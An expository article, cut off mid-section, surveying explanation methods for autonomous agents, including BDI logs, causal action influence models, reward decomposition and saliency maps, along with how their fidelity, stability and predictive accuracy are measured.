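# Domain-specific and transferable explanation methods for autonomous AI agents

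## What domain-specific and transferable explanations are

An autonomous agent pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and observing their results. It may be a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that books flights with software tools. People who use, test or supervise an agent often need to know why it acted as it did, and researchers have developed many methods to explain this. Some methods produce domain-specific explanations, which rely on knowledge that a person wrote or a program learned for one environment (the world the agent acts in). Engineers can apply other methods in a new environment, or on another robot or software platform, with little rework. These methods produce transferable explanations, which some authors call "domain-agnostic". A domain-specific explanation can give the agent's reasons in the terms of its task, while a transferable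 one may only list the inputs that most affected its choice.

### Explaining a series of actions

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. Its state is the information it has at a given moment, such as its position, its battery charge and the number of people in the corridor ahead. It chooses an action, such as turning left, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is often a neural network. If engineers trained the robot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, each action also earned a reward, a number that might be high for a delivery and negative for a collision. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the goal of such training as a policy that maximises the expected total reward.

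A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence of triples $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$, one for each step $t$, followed by a final state $s_T$. Here $s_t$ is the agent's internal state, $a_t$ is the action it took, and $o_t$ is the resulting observation.

Most early work on explainable AI concerned systems that make one decision at a time, such as image classifiers. Such a system is a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$, and explaining it usually means identifying which parts of $x$ produced $y$. Feature attribution methods do this by scoring how much each part of the input influenced the output. LIME, a well-known example, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single input and takes the scores from that model. SHAP, another well-known method, divides the credit for an output among the parts of the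 input.

Nothing prevents an engineer from running feature attribution on the robot's left turn. The result might be that the crowd sensor counted for a lot and the battery for little. But as Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), such scores do not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning makes the gap plain. In the notation of Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

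$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a').$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $P$ is the probability of reaching each next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. The right-hand side contains $Q$ again, one step later, so the value of the left turn includes the value of choices at junctions the robot has not yet reached. A ranking of the robot's present sensor readings leaves out those later choices.

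Failure is also harder to pin down. If the medicine arrives late, the whole trip was late, and a turn that looks odd may have been sensible given a mistake ten steps earlier. A person may therefore want different things explained. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: the policy as a whole (how does the robot choose routes?), a particular sequence (what happened on this trip?) or a single action (why did it turn left here?). Baier and colleagues add the decision-making algorithm and the agent's picture of its environment, since a robot that reasons correctly from an outdated floor plan can still end up at a locked door.

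### The classification by Sado and colleagues

The fullest account of the division between domain-specific and domain-agnostic methods is in *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, a review by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023). It defines domain-specific techniques as those that depend heavily on knowledge of the agent's world and cannot be used with other agents in other environments. Domain-agnostic techniques are independent of the domain and can be used across platforms.

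The preprint of the review by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) instead sorted techniques as "either domain-specific, domain-agnostic, or post-hoc" and treated the last two as portable. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method makes after the decision. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, an earlier review that Sado and colleagues drew on, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) write that such explanations do not necessarily trace the reasoning that led to the decision. Being post-hoc concerns how an explanation relates to the decision and leaves open whether the method will work in other domains. The journal version accordingly classifies techniques separately as transparent or post-hoc and as domain-specific or domain-agnostic.

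Some examples in the review have to be classified on both axes. ARTUE is an agent that detects when events depart from its plan, infers a hidden cause and sets a new goal. The review labels it "transparent" because its explanations are part of its own reasoning, and "domain-agnostic" because the scheme is not tied to one setting.

Sado and colleagues consider most explanation approaches for deliberative agents, which plan with an explicit model of the world, "over-fitted to the particular situation or environment". Such agents already have plans and a clear decision procedure, so a rich explanation is often easy to construct, but it degrades where the framework does not fully represent the agent's world. Sado and colleagues find domain-agnostic approaches mostly among reactive agents, which respond to the current state without a world model. They describe these approaches as "less extensive"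 and in need of much more research. Their literature search covered papers from 2016 to 2020, so their assessment predates language-model agents.

The verdict on deliberative agents also fits poorly with the review's own labels. Of the ten families of deliberative methods it describes, the review labels six domain-agnostic and four domain-specific. The families differ in size, and counting by paper might reverse the result, but the mismatch suggests that the labels and the verdict rest on different criteria. For example, the review classes the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, an interface that shows an operator a robot's goals, reasoning and projected outcomes, as domain-specific because fitting it to an application takes "significant effort". Effort is a matter of degree, whereas the review's definition covers only methods that cannot be used elsewhere at all.

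### What a method depends on, and what carries over

An explanation method can be domain-specific in more than one way. It can depend on the environment, as when a route explainer needs a floor plan of a particular hospital with its wards marked.

An explanation method can also depend on the agent's architecture. Saulières separates model-specific methods, built for a certain type of policy, from model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box and work from its observed behaviour or from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent. A method that computes heat maps from a neural network's gradients may transfer from one video game to the next unchanged, since it needs only the screen from the game, but it is useless on an agent made of hand-written rules, which has no gradients. Whether such a method counts as transferable therefore depends on whether the engineer plans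 to change the game or the type of agent.

People most easily overlook a method's dependence on an explanation vocabulary, the named objects, quantities and events used to state an explanation. Autonomous Policy Explanation, Hayes and Shah's method for answering questions such as "When do you do this?", is labelled domain-agnostic in the review. It answers using predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the state, each with an English phrase attached. The search over states is general, but somebody has to supply predicates specific to the domain, such as a hospital corridor. Likewise, Sado and colleagues label reward decomposition domain-independent, although its explanations of a simulated moon lander use categories, such as crash penalty and fuel cost, that people write by hand for that task.

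The word "reuse" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a procedure or to the model it produces. Ehsan and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, then trained a neural network on the recordings to turn the game state and the agent's action into a human-sounding reason. Sado and colleagues call this domain-agnostic, which is true of the procedure, since anyone can record people doing another task and train another network. But the trained network learned from people talking about Frogger, so a hospital robot would need new recordings and new training.

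Users may be able to transfer only part of what they learn from explanations. Someone who has read a hundred Frogger rationales knows how to read another, and perhaps knows not to take it as a literal record of the agent's computation. That skill could carry over to a hospital, but the user's picture of how the agent behaves may well not, and relying on it there carries some risk. Anjomshoae and colleagues note that people who get no explanation of an agent's behaviour make one up by ascribing mental states to it, whether or not these match its workings. Familiar phrasing in a new environment could lead users to do the same.

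Baier and colleagues surveyed explanation methods for planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, and concluded that "there exists no method that, in principle, doesn't apply to other sub-areas". Their best example is model reconciliation, a planning method that compares the agent's model of the task with the user's and explains the differences. For instance, a user who thinks a door is open learns that it is locked. The idea is also relevant to reinforcement learning, because users of those agents hold mistaken beliefs too, but Baier and colleagues found that very little work has ported it.

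The claim is probably right about procedures, and the qualifier "in principle" allows for most of the practical problems an engineer would worry about. A planner already has a written model of which actions are possible and what they do, but an agent trained by trial and error may have none, so somebody must write or learn one before model reconciliation can start. Baier and colleagues themselves attribute each subfield's choice of methods partly to the information available to the system. The claim is also only about subfields, and a method can apply to reinforcement learning in general but still need a new vocabulary for every game. The claim doesn't imply that explanations stay accurate after a method is transferred. That has to be measured, and the paper, which describes itself as a short overview, reports no experiments.

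### Four measures of accuracy

Of the 62 papers on explainable agents and robots that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, 32% reported no evaluation, 59% included a user study of whether explanations were useful and natural, and 9% used an algorithmic measure. An explanation can be useful and natural without being true. Measures related to truth assess different properties, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

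**Fidelity** is how well an explanation matches what actually drove the agent's behaviour. For single predictions researchers often measure it as imitation. *ABLE* (2025), which explains a classifier by fitting a small local model around one input, uses the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (f(x) - g(x))^2}{\sum (f(x) - \bar{f})^2},$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability from the classifier, $g(x)$ the probability from the local model and $\bar{f}$ the classifier's average. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always giving the average.

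For reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues describe a test in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marked as critical and check whether the agent's performance falls sharply. They can also remove what it marked as unimportant, in which case performance should barely change. This test gets closer to causes than checking how well a surrogate model imitates the agent. Suppose a hospital robot avoids crowds, and the corridor is crowded at noon every day except public holidays. A surrogate model that uses only the time of day will imitate the robot almost perfectly on other days, but removing the clock from the robot's inputs would not change its behavior, which shows that the robot doesn't rely on the time.

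Fidelity can also differ between parts of one explanation. *xSRL* (2024), a method for explaining agents that must balance a task against safety, separately measures how faithfully its explanations reflect the agent's actions, its choice between policies, and its estimates of task value and risk. For one agent, the explanation's error was 25.6% on task value, the lowest of any agent tested, and 62.8% on risk, the highest. A safety reviewer who saw only the task-value error would have overestimated the explanation's fidelity on risk.

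**Task prediction** tests whether a person or a program can predict the agent's next action from the explanation. Because many actions are easy to guess, these predictions are best compared with predictions made without the explanation. Sado and colleagues report that Hase and Bansal studied how explanations affect users' ability to predict an agent, and found that the explanations users considered good were not the same as the ones that helped. Accurate predictions do not guarantee fidelity, since the clock in the corridor example would also allow excellent predictions.

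**Stability** is how similar explanations remain under small changes. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) includes changes to the input, training data and model settings, and measures similarity as an average correlation over ten independently generated explanations. *ABLE* adds a little random noise to the input and compares the explanations before and after. If the explanation changes but the agent's behaviour doesn't, the explanation is suspect. However, explanations may also be stable because the method is insensitive. For example, a method that always gave the battery as the cause would get a perfect stability score.

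Someone who has to repair an agent most needs the **correct location of a failure**. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) describes related work on finding the responsible agent in a group, or the critical step at which a run went wrong. Its own task is to rank the components of a trajectory, such as user messages, tool results and memory, by how much they contribute to a given behaviour. The rankings can be compared with human-readable reference annotations.

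An explanation method can give stable results on one task but may not show what went wrong in a particular agent run. Chaduvula and colleagues found that feature attributions gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order every time. On two benchmarks for language-model agents, attribution could still indicate which broad kinds of behaviour went with success across many runs, but it could not reliably identify which constraint the agent had violated in a particular failed run.

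A plausible explanation can fail all four tests because they depend on the agent, while plausibility depends on what the reader expects. The Frogger network learned to produce what a person might have said while making the same move, so its training rewarded human-sounding reasons whether or not they matched the agent's. Chaduvula and colleagues raise a similar concern that language models' step-by-step rationales can be persuasive but differ from the causes of the behaviour.

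Suppose the hospital robot delivers late and the accompanying text reads, "I took the long corridor to avoid the crowd." Any nurse would accept that, but the explanation has poor fidelity. The robot still takes the long corridor after engineers clear the short one, because in training the short corridor had a reflective floor that confused its sensors. A nurse who relies on the explanation wrongly predicts the short route for the next quiet evening. When a visitor moves one metre to the left, the robot's route stays the same but the text now mentions the battery. Most of the delay came from an earlier step, when the robot recorded the wrong ward number and set off for the other end of the building.

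## Explanations built on a model of the environment

The text about the crowded corridor had poor fidelity because nothing connected it to the robot's decision process. Engineers can make that connection by modeling the robot's world, including the actions it can take, their effects and their rewards, and deriving explanations from the model. How well this works depends largely on whether the agent itself uses the model to make decisions or only the explanation program uses it.

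### Belief-desire-intention agents

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores the reasons for its actions as readable symbols. Its beliefs are statements about the world that it treats as true, its desires are outcomes it could pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a BDI robot as $M = \langle S, B, G, \Pi \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states that can occur, $B$ is what the robot currently believes, $G$ is what it is trying to achieve, and $\Pi$ is a library of plan templates. People usually write the plan library by hand, including the conditions under which each plan is available.

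The agent logs its beliefs, goals and actions as it runs. When a user asks about an action, a program selects from the log the beliefs and goals that explain it. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opens a window, which can be explained by a belief (he thought someone was outside) or a goal (he wanted to see who it was). They add that not everything in the log helps the listener, so the usefulness of an explanation depends largely on which entries the program selects.

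*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) sets out rules for selecting these reasons, using the record of what the agent did and a goal-plan tree, which shows the alternative ways to reach each goal and the steps each one requires. In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and can get it in the kitchen, in the office of its colleague Ann, or at a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a borrowed one. The office requires Ann to be in, and the shop requires money. Ann is out, and the agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

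If a user asks why the agent took its own card, the program returns six factors. The agent wanted kitchen coffee. It had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. It also preferred its own card to a borrowed one, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The full explanation is long for such a small action, but a contrastive explanation can be shorter. If a user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program gives only two factors: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The program omits goals and conditions that apply equally to both actions. It also omits the preconditions of earlier steps, on the assumption that a user who questions this step accepts the ones before it. Across 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of these contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full explanation had more than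 ten factors. Length may matter to users too, since people in Winikoff's study sometimes had less confidence in the system's choice after a full explanation than after none.

If the agent actually chooses plans by checking its beliefs and goals, the explanation is based on the same data the choice depended on. In that sense it is faithful by construction, and it doesn't require fitting a second model to imitate the agent.

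The preferences are an exception, because Winikoff's basic rules infer them from the agent's choices. If the agent took one of two open options, the program reports that the agent valued it more. An agent that picked at random would get the same explanation, and the stated preference would be false. Winikoff's trees can mark options that the agent tries in a fixed order, in which case the program reports no preference. Engineers can also write explicit values into the tree. Both remedies rely on the tree's author describing how the agent actually chooses.

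The guarantee also covers only the decisions that the BDI program makes. Suppose a hospital robot uses a BDI program to choose the next ward and a neural network to steer. Engineers can use the log to explain faithfully why the robot set off for ward 4, but the log doesn't record why the robot swerved near the lift. If engineers wrote a BDI program to describe a neural network's choices afterwards, the program would be a surrogate, and they would have to measure its fidelity as they would for any other surrogate.

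A faithful explanation can still contain a false belief. If the robot is stuck at a locked door because it believed the door was open, the explanation should report that belief so that the engineer knows what to correct. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) extends the log to include a justification for each mental state and when the agent formed or revised it, so that an observer can reconstruct how the robot came to believe the door was open. Recent work of this kind has kept the architecture and improved what the program records and selects.

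### The action influence model

Many reinforcement learning agents have no explicit beliefs or plans to log, only a network that has learned which actions tend to earn reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) generate explanations from a causal model instead. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation calculates one variable from the variables that affect it. Their action influence model also links each of these relationships to an action, and the relationship applies only when the agent takes that action.

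The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and attack each other. The agent has four actions, and the model has nine state variables. For instance, if the agent trains marines (action $A_m$), the equation $F_{A_n.A_m}(S,B)$ gives its number of units $A_n$ from its supply depots $S$ and barracks $B$.

People must supply the causal graph, which shows what each variable affects and through which action. The graph ends in the variables that earn reward, here the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The software then learns the size of each effect. It saves the state, action, reward and next state at every training step, draws random batches from this record and fits a regression for each equation. A step on which the agent built a supply depot updates only the equation that predicts depots from the number of workers.

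When a user asks why the agent took an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. To keep the answer short, it reports only the first variable in the chain, the variable just before the reward, and the reward itself.

"Why not" questions need a comparison. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds another supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The program proceeds as follows:

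1. It finds the chain for the action taken, which runs from supply depots through the number of units to destroyed units and buildings.
2. It finds the chain for the rejected action, which runs from barracks through the number of units to the same rewards.
3. It simulates a state in which building barracks would have been the best choice. This state has 3 supply depots, and the other listed values stay the same.
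4. It compares the two states and keeps only what differs, namely 1 supply depot against 3.

A sentence template then produces the answer that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This answer leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, which carry most of the information. It might be more helpful to say, "I have one depot, and I would build barracks if I had three."

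The paper does not show the calculation behind the 3. Under its formal definition, the program keeps the variables that lead into the rejected action at their current values and simulates the ones that follow, but the example does not list supply depots among the variables after barracks. Madumal and colleagues describe the simulated state as the "optimal" conditions for the rejected action, so a reader can follow the comparison but cannot check the number.

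Under these definitions, the answer to a plain "why" question doesn't depend on the trained policy. It consists of a path through the hand-drawn graph and the current values of the variables on it. The explanation for building a supply depot would therefore be the same whether the agent was trained or had acted at random in the same state. "Why not" answers do use the learned equations, but these describe how the game responds to actions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the paper, acknowledges that structural equations model the environment instead of the policy, so they show why an action would be a good idea, which may differ from why the agent chose it.

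### Task prediction in six environments

Madumal and colleagues tested whether a program could use the model to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program predicts the next value of a variable and compares it with the current value. It then picks the action attached to the variable that would change most. They describe this rule as an approximation, based on the idea that an agent near its best policy will take the action with the biggest effect.

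The table gives the action influence model's accuracy with three ways of fitting its equations. The last column comes from *Distal Explanations*, which tested a small decision tree that imitates the agent's policy directly.

| Environment | Number of actions | Linear regression | Decision-tree regression | Neural network | Tree imitating the policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 96.8% |
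| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker (walk on two legs) | 4, continuous | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 97.4% |

The figures are hard to compare across rows because a random guess would be right half the time in CartPole but only about 17% of the time in Taxi. The 74.2% in Taxi is therefore arguably the better result. The paper's table also has no baseline for always guessing the agent's most common action. That baseline could be high for StarCraft II if the agent mostly attacked.

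Madumal and colleagues conclude that the model predicts best in environments with a clear causal structure, such as StarCraft II. They attribute its weak result on BipedalWalker to the continuous actions (how hard to drive each joint), which they say it cannot handle accurately. The table is consistent with both claims but cannot establish either, because the learning algorithm, the number of variables and the type of action also differ between environments. The imitating tree also scored lowest on BipedalWalker, which suggests that the hand-drawn graph was not the only difficulty.

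The MountainCar result suggests that a clear causal structure is not enough for the action influence model to work well. A push changes the car's velocity, and velocity changes its position, yet the model reached only 69.7%, 19 percentage points below the imitating tree. This is probably because pushing left and pushing right affect the same variables, so looking for the biggest change does little to distinguish them. In StarCraft II, by contrast, building a depot changes the number of depots, and building barracks changes the number of barracks. The method may need each action to have its own visible effect, which is common in strategy games but rare in the control of a moving body.

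The most accurate explanations could also add the least. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object that when a game's rules give each unit fixed abilities, the arrows in an action influence model are always present, and a user learns little more from the explanation than from watching the game.

The imitating tree did better in all six environments, although its margin on LunarLander was under one percentage point. The comparison favours the tree because it was trained to predict the agent's action, which is what the test measures. The structural equations were trained to predict the next state, and the rule for turning those predictions into an action was added afterwards. Still, the result counts against any simple claim that a hand-written causal graph makes an explanation more accurate.

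These 2020 results are for small agents, and later researchers have tried to remove the hand-drawn graph. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2023) learn the graph through statistical tests and extend the method to continuous actions. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model $s' = f_\theta(s,a)$ of the environment alongside the policy and uses the derivative $\partial s'/\partial s$ to score how much each part of the state matters. That derivative measures how the next state depends on the present one, so it has the same limitation as the structural equations. The survey reports that these scores varied 82% less on average than random ones, but this is a weak test because any consistent method would vary less than random scores.

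### Reward decomposition

Instead of modelling how the environment works, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the parts of the agent's reward. An environment usually adds up everything good and bad about a step and gives the agent a single number. People can instead divide the reward into named types $c$, such as fuel cost and crash penalty, and the agent learns a separate value for each type:

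$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward of type $c$ that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The agent still chooses the action with the highest sum. To explain why it preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, the program computes the difference for each type,

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2),$$

and shows the differences as a bar chart.

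Juozapaitis and colleagues used Lunar Lander as one of their test environments. The agent can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. They changed the simulator slightly so that it reported eight reward types. Four concern crashing, landing safely and the two kinds of fuel. The other four are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide the agent while it learns. These concern the craft's angle, speed and distance from the landing pad, and whether its legs touch the ground.

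The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. The craft is descending quickly, and the agent fires the main engine instead of doing nothing.

| Reward type | $Q_c$, fire main engine | $Q_c$, do nothing | Difference $\Delta_c$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed (shaping) | −10 | −22 | +12 |
| Crash penalty | −8 | −14 | +6 |
| Landing bonus | 61 | 58 | +3 |
| Angle (shaping) | −5 | −7 | +2 |
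| Leg contact (shaping) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Side-engine fuel | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Distance from pad (shaping) | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| Main-engine fuel | −15 | −6 | −9 |
| **Total** | **48** | **39** | **+9** |

Eight differences are a lot to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the total disadvantage of the chosen action,

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c| = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.$$

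The program then looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs it:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d.$$

Speed alone gives 12, which is too little. Speed and the crash penalty together give 18, so these two form the set. To show why both are needed, the program removes the smaller advantage, which leaves $v = 18 - 6 = 12$, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds $v$. That set is main-engine fuel and distance from the pad, which add up to 13. The user learns that the agent fired the engine to slow down and avoid a crash, despite the fuel it would use and the less favourable position.

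A minimal sufficient explanation lists enough reasons to justify the agent's choice, but the agent might make the same choice without some of them. The crash penalty is part of the explanation here, yet without it the total advantage of firing the engine would fall only from 9 to 3, and the agent would still fire. The landing bonus and the angle, which the explanation leaves out, would make up for its absence. Without the speed reward, the total would fall to −3 and the agent would do nothing.

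*Strategy Masking* (2025) changes an agent's behaviour by multiplying each $Q_c$ by an adjustable weight before the agent compares actions. Engineers could also use these weights to test what decided this choice, for example by setting the weight for speed to zero and seeing whether the agent chooses a different action. The test is reliable only for the immediate choice, because the learned values assume that the agent will follow its original policy afterwards.

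Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most when the Lunar Lander agent was near the landing pad, but the minimal explanation contained the shaping rewards for speed and distance. These rewards governed nearly all of the agent's decisions. This finding is useful to designers, who add shaping rewards to aid training but want the agent to prioritize landing safely. However, the explanation covers only the rewards the agent expects, so it does not show which sensor reading led the agent to predict a large penalty for speed.

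An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), learns the value $Q_c$ of each reward type by moving it towards $r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$, where $r_c$ is the immediate reward of that type. This treats each type as if the agent would pursue only that type from the next step on. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action $a^+$ with the highest total value in the next state and move each $Q_c$ towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+)$. They prove that this gives the correct value for each type when the agent stores its values in a table, but the proof does not extend to neural networks.

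The comparison used a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An HRA agent directly below the treasure kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended, so it collected neither the treasure nor the gold. Its separate values showed that HRA preferred hitting the wall because this left both rewards available and HRA counted both in full, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode.

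Juozapaitis and colleagues call such explanations misleading, and they are misleading as forecasts, because the agent will not get the gold. But the agent did choose by adding up these mistaken values, so the explanation has high fidelity to the decision, which is how the researchers found the fault. The separate values also exposed a training error in which the network predicted large positive values for reward types that can only be negative.

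Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify both reward decomposition and the causal model of Madumal and colleagues as post-hoc. That label seems right for the causal model but less apt for reward decomposition, since the agent computes the separate values during training and uses their sum to act. The drawback is that engineers must build the decomposition into training or retrain an existing agent. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The values are less directly linked to the decision in these agents, because the network that produces them guides training but does not choose the action.

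Two papers from 2025 extend the sum over reward types. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each value by time step, so a user could see whether the fuel cost in the example arises now or during the final approach. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the Python code of the reward function and has it identify the components and rewrite the function to return them separately, which a person used to do. An engineer can check automatically that the new components add up to the original reward, but someone still has to check that they are named correctly.

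### When the model is wrong

Domain knowledge clearly lets an explanation express more. The tree that imitates the StarCraft II agent can show that the agent had four units and one barracks when it built a depot, and the causal graph also shows what the depot is for. In a study with 120 participants, Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations helped people predict the agent's behavior better than no explanation did. The evidence that domain knowledge improves fidelity is much weaker, and a wrong model can do real harm because its explanations are as fluent as a correct model's.

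Suppose an engineer builds an action influence model for the hospital robot. The graph has an arrow from taking the long corridor to meeting fewer people, and another from meeting fewer people to delivering on time. When a user asks why the robot took the long corridor, the program answers that the robot did so to meet fewer people and so deliver on time. If the long corridor is just as crowded, the fitted equation may show that taking it has almost no effect on the number of people met. The program would still give the same answer, because it follows the arrows regardless of the size of the effect. Regression also cannot add an arrow the engineer forgot to draw.

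Correcting the graph might not make the explanation accurate. Even if the long corridor really is quieter, the stated reason is false if the robot chose that route to avoid the short corridor's reflective floor.

*Distal Explanations* combines the graph with the imitating tree to get closer to the agent's reasons. The tree supplies the variables that predict the agent's choice, and the program removes those that are causally irrelevant to the action according to the graph. This makes answers shorter and more sensible, but it could also remove the evidence an auditor needs. If floor reflection predicted the robot's route in the tree, but the engineer's graph had no arrow from reflection to delivery, the program would remove reflection, the one variable that revealed the problem.

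A BDI agent acts on the same model that its explanations cite, so an error in the model affects both. For example, a wrong belief about a door leads to a wrong route and also appears in the explanation of that route. With reward decomposition, the main risk is a misleading name. If an engineer labels a robot's penalty for late delivery "safety", the sums remain correct, but the explanation wrongly attributes the robot's hurry to safety.

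Some of these errors can be detected during operation. ARTUE looks for a hidden cause when events depart from its plan, and Sado and colleagues note that flawed domain knowledge or a mistaken perception can produce the same kind of mismatch. Engineers could monitor structural equations for similar mismatches, and Madumal and colleagues note that people can test assumptions about causal direction against data. Such a check can show that the model of the hospital is wrong, but only a test on the robot can show whether crowds affect its decisions. Madumal and colleagues report no experiment with a deliberately wrong graph, so their results don't show how many errors a graph can contain before its explanations mislead people.

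## Explanations computed from the agent's policy and behaviour

An engineer can learn about an agent by experimenting on it, even without a causal graph or plan library. She can change its input and see whether its output changes, or replay the moments when its choice mattered most. She can also fit a readable model to its choices, or train a text generator to give reasons for them. The same code can run on a video game or a hospital robot, but someone who knows the environment has to interpret or label the results.

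| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation saliency | An agent that takes images, and its action scores | A heat map for each frame | The reader infers a strategy that the agent doesn't have |
| Behaviour summary | Recorded runs and the agent's value estimates | A few short clips | Close decisions and dangers unknown to the agent are missing |
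| Surrogate tree | The agent, a simulator and a list of state features | A tree of yes-or-no tests | A tree small enough to read disagrees with the agent |
| Rationale generation | States and actions paired with people's spoken reasons | A sentence for each action | The reason is one a person would have had |

### Perturbation saliency

A saliency map is a heat map that shows how much each region of an image influenced a network's output. Early maps for game-playing agents used the network's gradients and were often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead removed information from one small region of the screen at a time. A grey square would have added edges and a colour that the game doesn't contain, so they blurred the region. For frame $I_t$ and a position $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

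$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t).$$

Here $B_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is largest at $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, so the blur affects only that neighbourhood. The saliency of the position is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before the network converts them into probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one altered. Greydanus and colleagues computed this at every fifth pixel in each direction. For their 80-by-80 images that means 256 altered copies of every frame.

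The formula measures how much the scores change, which does not always show whether the agent would act differently. Suppose three actions have scores 2, 1 and 0. If a blur changes them to 3, 2 and 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the probabilities of the actions stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. If another blur changes the scores to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the saliency is only 0.36, yet the agent now prefers the second action.

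Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents trained to rely on a known cue. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded an expert's most likely move, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents received random hints and had to learn from the game itself. The two groups played alike, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. This is good evidence that the method can reveal a shortcut when researchers already know where to look.

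Most of Greydanus and colleagues' other findings relied on interpretation. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent often beat its opponent with a shot that could not be returned. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle. They concluded that the agent had memorised a precise routine against a predictable opponent. That may be right, but the agent also had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. If the agent was tracking the ball from earlier frames, blurring it once would have had little effect.

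The maps were more useful for deciding what to investigate. In Ms Pac-Man, the highlighted areas did not include the ghosts that the agent was supposed to avoid. Greydanus and colleagues therefore checked the reward and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### Testing what people read into the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers in a set of 90. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three had further experimental support.

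Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the game. They used a version of the Atari games that let them move a wall or an enemy and then draw the screen as usual. A saliency method instead changes pixels, often into an image that the game could never produce. They reasoned that if an agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel", its saliency should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

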